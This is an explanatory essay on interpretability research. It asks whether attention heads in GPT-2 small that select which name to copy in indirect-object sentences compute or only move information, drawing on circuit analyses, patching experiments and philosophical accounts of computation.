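# Does an attention head that selects which token to copy compute, or only move information?

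## What does an attention head do when it copies a token?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It brings information from earlier places in a text to later ones. Some heads do this in a way that looks simple. They select one earlier word and copy it to the output. For example, GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced that answer back through the model and found that the heads that write the name into the output mostly copy whichever name they attend to. They called the task of predicting this name indirect object identification, or IOI.

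If those heads had attended to the other name, they would have copied "John" just as well, and the answer would have been wrong. So copying alone cannot explain why the model gets the sentence right, and the explanation must include the choice of what to copy. Making that choice may be part of the computation that solves the task, or the heads may only pass on an answer that earlier parts of the model had already computed. Which is true depends on how a head works, and the mathematics of a single head is short enough to write out in full.

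### Tokens, layers and logits

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. The names in the IOI sentences are single tokens for GPT-2. Longer or rarer words break into several tokens. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

At every token position, the model keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer reads from it and adds its own result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. By the middle of the model, the vector at a name's position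 can hold much more than which name it is.

Two kinds of layer write to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a block of ordinary artificial neurons, can transform the information in the vector at one position but has no access to other positions. An attention layer connects positions through several heads that run in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small, and each head adds its own contribution to the stream. A head working at one position can read only from that position and earlier ones.

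After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. In the IOI sentence, the final position is the last "to", a dozen tokens after "Mary". One head, or several in sequence, must carry the name there, because no other part of the architecture moves information between positions. To measure the model's performance, Wang and colleagues subtract the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". When this logit difference is positive, the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

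### From scores to output

Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. A head multiplies this vector by three matrices, which training has set, and gets three shorter vectors: a query $W_Q x_j$, a key $W_K x_j$ and a value $W_V x_j$. The query encodes what the current position should match, the key encodes what a position offers for matching, and the value is what the head carries over if it attends there. For a current position $i$, the head then computes

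$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

The first expression is the attention score, the match between the query at $i$ and the key at $j$. (Implementations also divide it by a constant, which doesn't matter here.) The second is a softmax again, which turns the scores into positive weights, called the attention pattern. The weights sum to one, so a head can give more attention to one token only by giving less to the others. The head then averages the values with these weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream.

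The four matrices act only in pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ combine into one matrix that determines the scores, and $W_O$ and $W_V$ combine into another, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, that determines what the head writes once the weights are given. Elhage and colleagues call the first the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit. This description is still standard. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives the output of an attention layer as a weighted sum of OV outputs, with the QK circuit determining the weights. It also notes that $W_{OV}$ is as wide as the residual stream but has only the rank of the head's internal dimension. That dimension is often 64 or 128, while the stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a head carries only a small part of what is present at the position it reads.

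### A head with two names

Suppose a head at the last "to" gives "Mary" an attention score 2 higher than "John" and attends very little to anything else. The softmax turns that gap into weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Suppose also the OV circuit adds 4 logits to a name per unit of attention weight on it. "Mary" then gains about 3.52 logits and "John" about 0.48, so "Mary" leads by about 3. If no other component affected these two logits, "Mary" would be roughly 21 times as probable as "John".

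Now make the two scores equal. Each name gets a weight of 0.5 and gains 2 logits, and the lead is zero. Give "John" the higher score by 2 and he leads by 3.05. The OV circuit is the same in all three cases. In general the lead is

$$4 \times (A_{\text{Mary}} - A_{\text{John}}),$$

which means that a stronger OV circuit can widen a lead that the attention pattern has already produced, but it cannot produce one. With 8 logits per unit instead of 4, an even split of attention still gives zero.

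Real heads behave roughly like this one. Over 500 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.81 between the attention that the copying heads paid to a name and how far the heads' output pointed towards that name's logit. The second measure is approximate because they had to leave out a normalisation step that GPT-2 applies just before the unembedding. The correlation supports the proportionality in the example but doesn't show that the constant is the same for every name.

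### "Moving information"

Elhage and colleagues give the best-known description of what heads do: "The fundamental action of attention heads is moving information." Their argument, which is narrower than that sentence may suggest, is that which tokens a head reads from is "completely separable" from what it reads there and how it writes the result. In the formula, the weights $A_{ij}$ come from one pair of matrices and the content $W_{OV}\,x_j$ from the other, so two positions that attend equally to the same source token receive exactly the same thing from it.

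That causes a defect, which Elhage and colleagues frequently found in the weights of a transformer with a single layer of attention and no MLPs. Suppose one of its heads attends back to "keep" and helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head reads the same source token at "in" and at "at", so it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in both places. The model therefore also gives extra probability to "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A mechanism that could vary the content with the destination would not have this defect.

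The algebraic separation is beyond dispute, but it leaves open how much computation goes into the attention pattern. Even in that one-layer model, heads that copied tended to attend back only to tokens that could plausibly come next, so the QK circuit already encoded some information about which words follow which. In a deeper model, the scores can depend on anything earlier layers have written into the vectors used to compute them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group at Anthropic, uses slightly different wording and describes attention layers as ones that "conditionally move and process information between context positions"; the condition is in the QK circuit.

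### How to tell whether a head copies

If a head's OV circuit copies, attending to a token should raise that token's logit. To check this for every token at once, Elhage and colleagues multiply out the whole path from input to output, $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$, where $W_E$ is the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ is the unembedding. Each entry of $M$ gives the effect of attending to one token on the logit of one output token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, $M$ has some 2.5 billion entries, too many to read without a summary.

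"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses the eigenvalues of $M$ to measure copying. An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination of tokens that $M$ maps onto a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue therefore corresponds to a group of tokens that raise their own logits when the head attends to them. The group might be all plural words, or one word with and without a capital letter. Dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their magnitudes gives a score between −1 and 1. A random matrix scores near zero because its positive and negative eigenvalues tend to balance. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were clearly copying, and inspecting the weights supported this result.

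The score can mislead, though. Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix may have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it should copy. For example, in a vocabulary of two names, attention to "Mary" might add 4 to the logit of "Mary" and subtract 2 from that of "John", while attention to "John" adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and subtracts 1 from that of "John". The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the score is a perfect 1, but the head promotes "Mary" whichever name it attends to. It copies only in the sense that the total effect of the names on their own logits, 4 minus 1, is positive.

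Copying can also be defined by the diagonal of $M$, which holds each token's effect on itself, or by how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, or at least ranks it among the few it raises most. These measures largely agreed on the heads in the 2021 study, but Elhage and colleagues declined to call any of them a fully robust definition. One reason was the occasional pathological matrix. Another was that in somewhat larger models they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than any single token. These heads help the model choose the right pronoun or verb ending.

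Later researchers have mostly used whichever measure suited their model. *ReDeEP* (2024), a study of false statements by models that answer from retrieved documents, found that calculating eigenvalues took too much computation for large models, so it estimated the share of positive ones from the trace, the sum of the diagonal. The trace equals the sum of the eigenvalues, but it is only a rough guide to the share that are positive because a few large positive ones can outweigh many small negative ones. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) labels one head of a two-head, one-layer model as copying and the other as suppressing the wrong name. The first head fits its label well. The second has an OV circuit with half its eigenvalues positive and the other half complex with negative real parts, so interpreting it as suppression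 requires further evidence.

For IOI, Wang and colleagues devised a useful measure called the copy score. They take the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP layer, pass it through a head's OV matrix as though the head attended only to that name, and convert the result to logits. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name is among the top five tokens. The three main heads that write the answer in GPT-2 small score above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, and they score 98% with the sign of their OV matrices flipped. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses the same score to track such heads during training.

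The copy score shows that these are mover heads, meaning heads that raise the logit of whichever token they attend to. Experimenters calculate it as if the head attended only to a name they picked, so a head could score 100% and still attend to the wrong name in every sentence.

### Features and patching

To study how a head attends to the right name, researchers need a way to describe what the residual stream contains. The usual unit is the feature, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable property of the text. A vector in the stream is then approximately a weighted sum of features. Kamath and colleagues give a simple example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about an "Aunt Sally", the position of "Sally" carries features for the name and a feature indicating that the previous token was "Aunt". A later head can use the "Aunt" feature to find the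 position and then copy the name information from it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) explains that the company's researchers had no method for extracting features from a model in 2021, so they used eigenvalues instead.

Finding a feature in the stream does not show that the model uses it. To test that, researchers intervene, most often by patching. They save an internal activation from a run on one prompt, substitute it for the corresponding activation in a run on another, and check how the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Replacing its state at one layer of that prompt with the state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changes the completion to "Paris", so the patched state was enough, in that setting, to determine the change of city.

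The direction of the patch matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results when an answer requires two components, because breaking either one ruins the answer but restoring only one does not recover it. Path patching, a finer version, lets the replaced activation reach only one chosen later component, so an experimenter can test, for example, how one head influences another's queries.

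Patching also measures copying from the head's behaviour on a prompt rather than from its matrices. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) takes one head's output on repeated text, patches it into a run where the first half of the text is scrambled, and checks which tokens become more probable. It finds two kinds of copying. Some heads make the next token more probable. Others make the token after next more probable in a word that spans several tokens, which suggests that they copy the whole word or concept.

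The components that patching can find depend on how the two prompts differ, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain for IOI. Their original prompt has the names in the order John, Mary, John, and the answer is "Mary", the second name. Changing the last name to "Mary" makes the answer "John", the first name, so both the answer and its position change. Changing the names to Mary, John, Mary also makes the answer "John", but the answer is still the second name. Patching between the original and this last prompt can therefore find components that track which name is the answer, but it will miss any that track only the answer's position.

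## How does GPT-2 small choose which name to copy?

The three heads that write "Mary" into GPT-2 small's output would copy "John" just as readily, so something must determine which name they attend to. Wang and colleagues traced how this happens on sentences they built from 15 templates, with names from a list of 100 common first names and with both orders of the two names in the opening clause. Over 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit is 3.56 higher on average. The right name's average probability is only 49%, but most of the rest goes to words that are neither name.

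A model can complete every one of these sentences correctly by listing the names so far, removing any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads do roughly this. They refer to each head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching replaces a head's output and lets the change spread through all later computation, so a large effect on the answer could come from the head directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two.

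Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether head 8.6 affects the query of head 9.9. The comparison prompt has the same wording with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to". Its grammar is the same but no name repeats, so it gives the model no reason to prefer one name. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save all the activations.
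2. Run the original prompt again with every attention head frozen at its saved output, except 8.6, which gets its output from the three-name prompt. The MLP layers recompute as usual.
3. Record the query that 9.9 would form in that run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, insert only the recorded query, let everything after it recompute, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every path from head 8.6 to head 9.9 that passes through a third head. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They worked backwards from the logits to the heads that affect them directly, then to the heads that affect those. The mechanism is easier to follow in the order the model runs.

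### At the second "John"

After "When Mary and John went to the store", either person could still receive the drink. The model gets the information it needs at the second "John", where two small groups of heads act.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues call duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" back to the first. They also attend to earlier occurrences of the current token in sequences of random tokens, so they probably detect repeated tokens in general, not just names.

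Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John". Earlier in the model, heads 2.2 and 4.11 have written at "went" that the token before it was "John", and the queries of 5.5 and 6.9 match that information. Both are induction heads, which find the previous occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated sequence, which here would mean predicting "went" again. In the IOI circuit, their output can instead carry the position of the first "John", because where they attend depends on that position.

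Both groups of heads write to the residual stream at the second "John", in effect recording that this name has occurred before and where. Wang and colleagues call this a pointer because the heads pass on the location of a piece of information instead of the information itself. They inferred the pointer from patching and did not confirm it in the weights. For example, they say they did not have time to check whether the OV matrices of the duplicate token heads copy information about position.

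### At the final "to"

The information that "John" is repeated is now at the second "John", but the model predicts the next word at the final "to". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) carry this information across. From "to", they give the second "John" an average attention weight of 0.51, read what the earlier heads wrote there, and write a signal into the residual stream at "to".

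This signal enters the queries of the name mover heads in the next layers. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from all four heads to those queries at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads therefore normally keep the name movers' attention away from the subject of the second clause, and Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads, with S for subject. The S-inhibition heads seldom attend to the first "John" themselves, so they can get its position only from what the duplicate token and induction heads have written at the second "John".

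The name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then compare their queries at "to" with the keys at earlier positions. They give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59 and copy it as described above. Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this reduces the model's loss when it makes a confident mistake. Other heads can take over if an experimenter removes the three name movers.

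### The name or its position

The S-inhibition heads could steer attention away from "John" by passing on either of two signals, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal and the position signal. The token signal is the name itself, and it would make the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it occurs. The position signal is the location of the first "John", and it would make the name movers attend less to that position, whatever word is there. Both signals lead to the same choice in an ordinary IOI sentence, so the researchers needed sentences in which they lead to different choices.

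They made these by altering the original sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

- "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Peter gave a drink to" keeps the repeated name in the same place but changes which name it is. The position signal is intact and the token signal is irrelevant to Mary and John.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name, but its first mention now stands where "Mary" was. The token signal is intact and the position signal is inverted.
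- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" inverts both.

By combining such changes, they got six kinds of sentence. They ran the model on each, took the output of the S-inhibition heads, and inserted it into a run on the original sentence. The words the model was reading stayed the same in every case, and only the output of those four heads differed. The average logit difference between "Mary" and "John" came out as follows:

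| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone is enough to make the model prefer "John". Inverting the token signal alone weakens the preference for "Mary" but doesn't reverse it. Wang and colleagues found that a sum fits the six values well:

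$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The position signal counts for more than twice as much as the token signal. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference.

The bottom right cell of the table is perhaps the most important for showing where the choice comes from. With both signals inverted, the model favours "John" almost as strongly as it normally favours "Mary". Changing the output of four heads was enough to make the name movers attend to "John" and copy it, even though nothing changed at the positions of the two names in the opening clause.

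Wang and colleagues also looked for the source of the position signal by patching the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching in output from sentences with an altered position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in output from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So the position signal starts in these earlier heads, and the S-inhibition heads relay it. The token signal must come from somewhere else. The obvious possible source is the second "John", since the S-inhibition heads attend to it and could read the name there.

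The content of the position signal is less clear. Lengthening the start of a sentence moves every name to a later position but keeps the distance between the two mentions of "John" the same. Patching in S-inhibition output from such sentences left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57 instead of 3.56. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the signal to consist mostly of the distance between the two mentions, but say they have no complete answer.

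### The rule behind the choice

If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when the right name is repeated too. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that mentions the right name again. In one passage, they put "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John giving Mary a bottle of milk. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary IOI sentences. Adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors, since the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time when the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary.

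Mary's good day is irrelevant to who gets the milk, but mentioning it affects GPT-2 small's prediction because it repeats her name, and the model relies on repetition. In the standard sentences, the repeated name is the giver's, so the heads can get those sentences right without representing who is giving and who is receiving.

The result also shows that the simple rule is incomplete. Applied strictly, it would rule out both names and leave the model to choose at random, yet the model still prefers the right name in more than three quarters of the passages. It may weigh the two repetitions differently or use some other cue. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John" in these passages, but they did not investigate the effect. They also acknowledge that someone could have thought of such passages without knowing the circuit.

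### Looking inside the heads

Wang and colleagues published these findings in November 2022, about a three-year-old model with 124 million parameters. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, they again found that only a few heads affected the logits directly, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names. Their account of GPT-2 small is also incomplete. When they replaced the output of all other heads with averages, the 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference. But they also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets that left the two up to 3.09 logits apart. They did not work out what the MLP layers contribute, although the model fails at the task without the MLP layers after the first. They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

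*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) partly answers that last question. The paper splits each of the 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small into 6,144 components. Each component responds to one direction in its input, writes one direction in its output, and is active only on some tokens. The paper then follows the Mary and John sentence through these components.

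In head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, they found a query component that is active on prepositions such as "to". This component matches a key component that is active on names and pronouns, and more strongly on repeated ones. When they deleted the pair from the weights, the head's attention from "to" to the second "John" dropped sharply. So the head appears to attend to the second "John" because "to" is a preposition and "John" is a repeated name. Components in heads 3.0 and 5.5 that respond to repetition are among the strongest inputs to 8.6 at the second "John", which agrees with the order of steps that Wang and colleagues proposed.

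It is less clear how the name mover 9.6 selects "Mary". Its most important key component at "Mary" is active on names in general. The matching query components are active on prepositions and verbs connected with a person, and in contexts around a certain name, and they receive input from 8.6. Deleting these components moves attention away from "Mary". But Cao and colleagues found no component specific to "Mary", even among those that determine what the head copies. The most influential of those responds to female words, promoting female names and suppressing male ones. Gender would be enough to tell the names apart in a sentence with one woman and one man, but the head must copy more than gender, because the copy score requires the name itself to be among the top five tokens. Cao and colleagues studied only one sentence in detail, and they measured how the deletions affected attention, not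 the final answer.

Another approach starts from the attention score. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, use a standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, to break a head's QK matrix into separate channels. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

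Each term in the sum is one channel, with strength $\sigma_k$. A channel contributes to the score only if the residual stream has a nonzero projection onto $u_k$ at the query position and onto $v_k$ at the key position. Because the stream is a sum of what earlier components wrote, the method can trace each contribution back to the component it came from.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) refined this method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They ranked the contributions by their effect on the attention weight, removed them, largest first, until the weight fell below a threshold, and took the removed contributions as the explanation. They built 3,000 IOI sentences and traced those the model got right. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups depending on which name came first, regardless of the sentence's wording. The name mover 9.9 appeared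 in both groups but received different signals in each.

In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to". Head 9.9's query at "to" then matches its key at "Kelly", and the head attends to "Kelly". The examples that activate this feature most strongly come largely from code and technical text, such as a "2" after a "1" or a "y" after an "x", so the feature seems to have little to do with people or giving.

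This slightly changes the account of inhibition. Attention weights sum to one, so a query that favours "Kelly" reduces attention to "Jack", just as a query that disfavours "Jack" would. This also fits the finding that position matters more than the name, since "second item" is a kind of position.

When the right name comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", that feature cannot identify it. Franco and colleagues found vaguer cues instead, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". The signals in 9.9's query for the two name orders point in partly opposite directions (their similarity is negative). One would expect this if the query favours the second name in one order and disfavours it in the other, but the labels for when the right name comes first are too vague to confirm this.

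These results qualify an assumption made by Wang and colleagues, who focused on the name movers' queries because they thought the key at the right name, which comes early in the sentence, was unlikely to hold much task-specific information. Evidently the key can hold more than the name. At "Kelly", the model has already read "Jack and", so it can mark "Kelly" as the second of a pair. Several MLP layers also mark the right name as a proper noun, which increases the attention it gets from 9.9 and 10.0. But no key in the opening clause can indicate which name will be repeated, because the model computes each key only from its own position and earlier ones.

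The descriptions of these features may be inaccurate. A language model wrote them from examples, and in the researchers' own test, about 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fit them better than it fit random text. The method also does not trace what caused the MLP layers to write a feature. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits group by wording instead of by name order, and in the larger Gemma-2 2B neither grouping is clear.

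A feature may also be associated with an outcome without helping to cause it. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI sentences and found that it failed on 93.3% of those in which the object given was "the keys", compared with 7.5% of the others. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the wrong sense of the word was interfering. But removing the feature lowered accuracy on those sentences from 6.7% to 4.4%. When they repeated the analysis with five different random seeds, "the keys" caused trouble each time, but this feature had the strongest association with failure only once. The result shows that an object that should make no difference to the choice of name can affect the task, for reasons nobody has yet explained. It doesn't show that the name movers attended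 to the wrong person, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, which is a stricter standard than comparing two logits.

The finer analyses don't change the main account. When a name mover acts at the final "to", its query carries a signal that amounts to "avoid this name". The keys at "Mary" and the first "John", which the model computed before it reached the second "John", carry the candidates. The query and keys are combined only inside the name mover, where how well they match sets the attention weights. The dispute is over whether this matching helps work out the answer or only carries out a choice that the query already contained.

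## What would make selecting a token count as computing?

Researchers can agree on every equation for an attention head and still describe what it does in different words. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a philosophical survey of research on how these models work inside, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) call heads "sophisticated routers and information integrators". They say heads fetch information from earlier positions, and MLP layers then process, refine and enrich it. Kamath and colleagues, however, say that attention layers "move and process" information.

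Moving information and computing are more alike than they seem. Beckmann and Queloz note that the dot product and the softmax make a head selective, much as an activation function makes an MLP layer selective, and that a head's value and output matrices can themselves combine and recall information. They still treat MLP layers as the main place where information is combined and recalled, because those layers use larger matrices and hold more than two thirds of a model's parameters. That is a reason to expect most of the processing to happen in MLP layers, but it doesn't show what any particular head does.

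Elhage and colleagues called moving information the fundamental action of heads, but even they made an exception for heads that change *where* a later head attends. When one head changes *what* a later head carries, the two together amount to one longer movement, but they write that a change in where the later head attends "is not reducible in this way". The S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend by altering the name movers' queries.

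People who say that a head computes, or that it only moves information, seem to rely on at least six different criteria, often without stating them. A useful comparison for each is a head that always attends one position back and copies what it finds there, as heads 2.2 and 4.11 in GPT-2 small roughly do. If any head only moves information, this one does, so a criterion that it meets cannot show that a name mover does anything more. (Real heads of this kind may be less simple. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found that the heads carrying "Aunt" to "Sally" match features for first names with features for titles.)

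### Changing the content

In everyday speech, moving something means delivering it unchanged. By this standard, a name mover only moves names, because it reads "Mary" and outputs "Mary". Its OV matrix does change the vector, turning a representation of a name in the text into one that raises that name's logit, but the vector still represents the same name. The previous-token head also changes the vector it copies without changing which word it represents.

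This criterion rules out too much. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini points out in *Does Computation Require Representation?*, a blog post, that people can program a computer to alphabetise meaningless strings of letters. Every string in the sorted list was already in the unsorted one. A program that returns the largest of several numbers also outputs one of its inputs unchanged. Piccinini (2007) requires in *Computing Mechanisms* that any account of computation count the clear cases, such as calculators and digital computers, as computing. An account that excluded sorting would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

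### Joint dependence

Another criterion is that the output depends non-linearly on several inputs jointly, so that the effect of one input varies with another. A name mover meets this criterion because its attention weights depend on the query and all the keys together. The same vector at "Mary" can therefore have a large effect on the logits with one query and almost none with another.

To show where this dependence comes from, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a one-layer model without MLPs, recording its attention patterns, and then running it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens (leaving normalisation aside), so everything non-linear in the first run came from how the model set the patterns. The previous-token head has the same pattern whatever the text, so it fails this criterion.

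Joint dependence thus distinguishes selecting from copying, but it is a poor definition of computing. A pocket calculator that could only add would still compute, even though addition is linear. And the normalisation step in GPT-2 rescales each vector by a measure of its spread, which is a non-linear function of all its entries, yet hardly anyone would say that this step helps work out who gets the drink.

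### Following a rule

Piccinini's account is one of the main philosophical theories of computation in physical systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) explains that, on this account, a system computes if it is a mechanism whose function includes processing "vehicles" by a rule that is sensitive to differences between parts of those vehicles. A vehicle is a variable whose values can enter the system, change there and leave. The rule must also be medium-independent, so the same computation could run on different hardware. The vehicles need not represent anything.

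For a name mover, the vehicles are the numbers in the residual stream, their parts are the vectors at different positions, and the rule is the attention formula. The formula gives the same result on any chip that can do the arithmetic. Whether the head has a function is more debatable, but training kept the weights that improved the model's predictions, and Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument that this kind of selection is enough for a model's internal states to have functions. So the name mover probably computes in Piccinini's sense.

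The previous-token head probably does too. It follows a general rule for turning one string into another: "write at each position what stood one position earlier". Piccinini's account is meant to separate computers from things like hurricanes and digestive systems, not to sort a computer's parts into those that compute and those that transport. His analysis of a computer does list processors and memory units as different components, but it ends with logic gates, which he treats as primitive computing components even though each performs only a trivial operation on a pair of bits. So a name mover's simplicity is no reason to deny that it computes.

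Critics think the account may include far more than that. When a commenter on Piccinini's blog post asked whether simple enzymes would qualify, Piccinini replied about a similar case, bacteria, and said the question is empirical. Maley (2023) argues in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that the problem is medium independence, because on one reading of the term too many things compute, and on the other brains cannot be shown to compute.

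Piccinini's approach does raise the useful question of which rule a component follows. When Wang and colleagues inverted both inhibition signals, the model answered incorrectly, but the name movers handled the altered query as they normally would. The name movers' rule is to match keys against a query, and it takes the whole circuit to find the person who receives the drink.

### Performing a step of the algorithm

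The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementational level covers how the hardware realises them. Whether a name mover computes is a question for the algorithmic level, not the computational level, because it depends on whether the name mover performs a step of the procedure. Although a name mover is a small part of the model, the question doesn't belong at the implementational level, because Marr's levels are not levels of parts and wholes (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015).

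In the procedure that Wang and colleagues proposed, the name mover performs the last step, outputting the name that remains. One could also credit it with part of removing the repeated name, since the inhibition signal works through its attention. Or one could describe the procedure as finding which of the two positions holds the repeated name and then looking up the name at the other, in which case the name mover does the lookup.

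A head that selects a token performs a step under each of these descriptions, but so does a head that only copies. Algorithms often include instructions such as "set *b* equal to *a*". The induction heads in GPT-2 small rely on what heads 2.2 and 4.11 copied, so the copying those two heads do is also a step.

### Information about the answer

Some arguments that heads only move information start from information theory. The mutual information between two variables, $I(X;Y)$, is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. The data-processing inequality states that no function $t$ applied to $X$ can increase it:

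$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

Everything inside the model is a function of the prompt, so by the data processing inequality, no stage can contain information about the right name that the prompt lacked. The same limit applies to MLP layers, to the model as a whole, and to a calculator, since "17 × 23" already contains all the information about the product. If computing required creating information, nothing would count as computing, so the inequality doesn't show that a name mover only moves information.

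This measure gives an even stranger result at a single position, where only the "routers" can add information. A head can bring in information from other positions, but the MLP layers, the "processors", read only the vector at their own position and so can never increase the information there.

A more promising criterion compares the head's output with each of its inputs separately. Suppose that both names are drawn at random from a list of 100, that either is equally likely to be the repeated one, and that the name mover's query contains only the position signal. With no input, the uncertainty about the right name is $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits. The query alone doesn't reduce it, because "not the second position" doesn't favour any name. The two names in the opening clause reduce it to 1 bit, because either could be right. The output of a head that selects correctly reduces it to zero,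 so the output has information about the answer that neither the query nor the candidates have alone. The previous-token head can't do this because it has only one source.

That verdict depends on two assumptions. The first is that no earlier component has already written "Mary" into the query. If one had, the name mover's output would add no information to what the query already contained. The second concerns what counts as the answer. The position signal alone contains no information about the answer if the answer is "Mary", but it fully specifies the answer if the answer is "the first name", in which case the name mover only has to fetch the word.

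### Usable information

Mutual information does not depend on how hard it is to extract an answer. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encryption. If the public key is known, an encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any fact about the plain text, because unlimited computing power could decrypt the message. A reader without that power can learn almost nothing from the message until someone decrypts it.

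Their remedy is to measure information relative to a reader. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods that the reader can use. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the smallest average surprise that any method in the set can achieve, and the usable information is the reduction that $X$ brings:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

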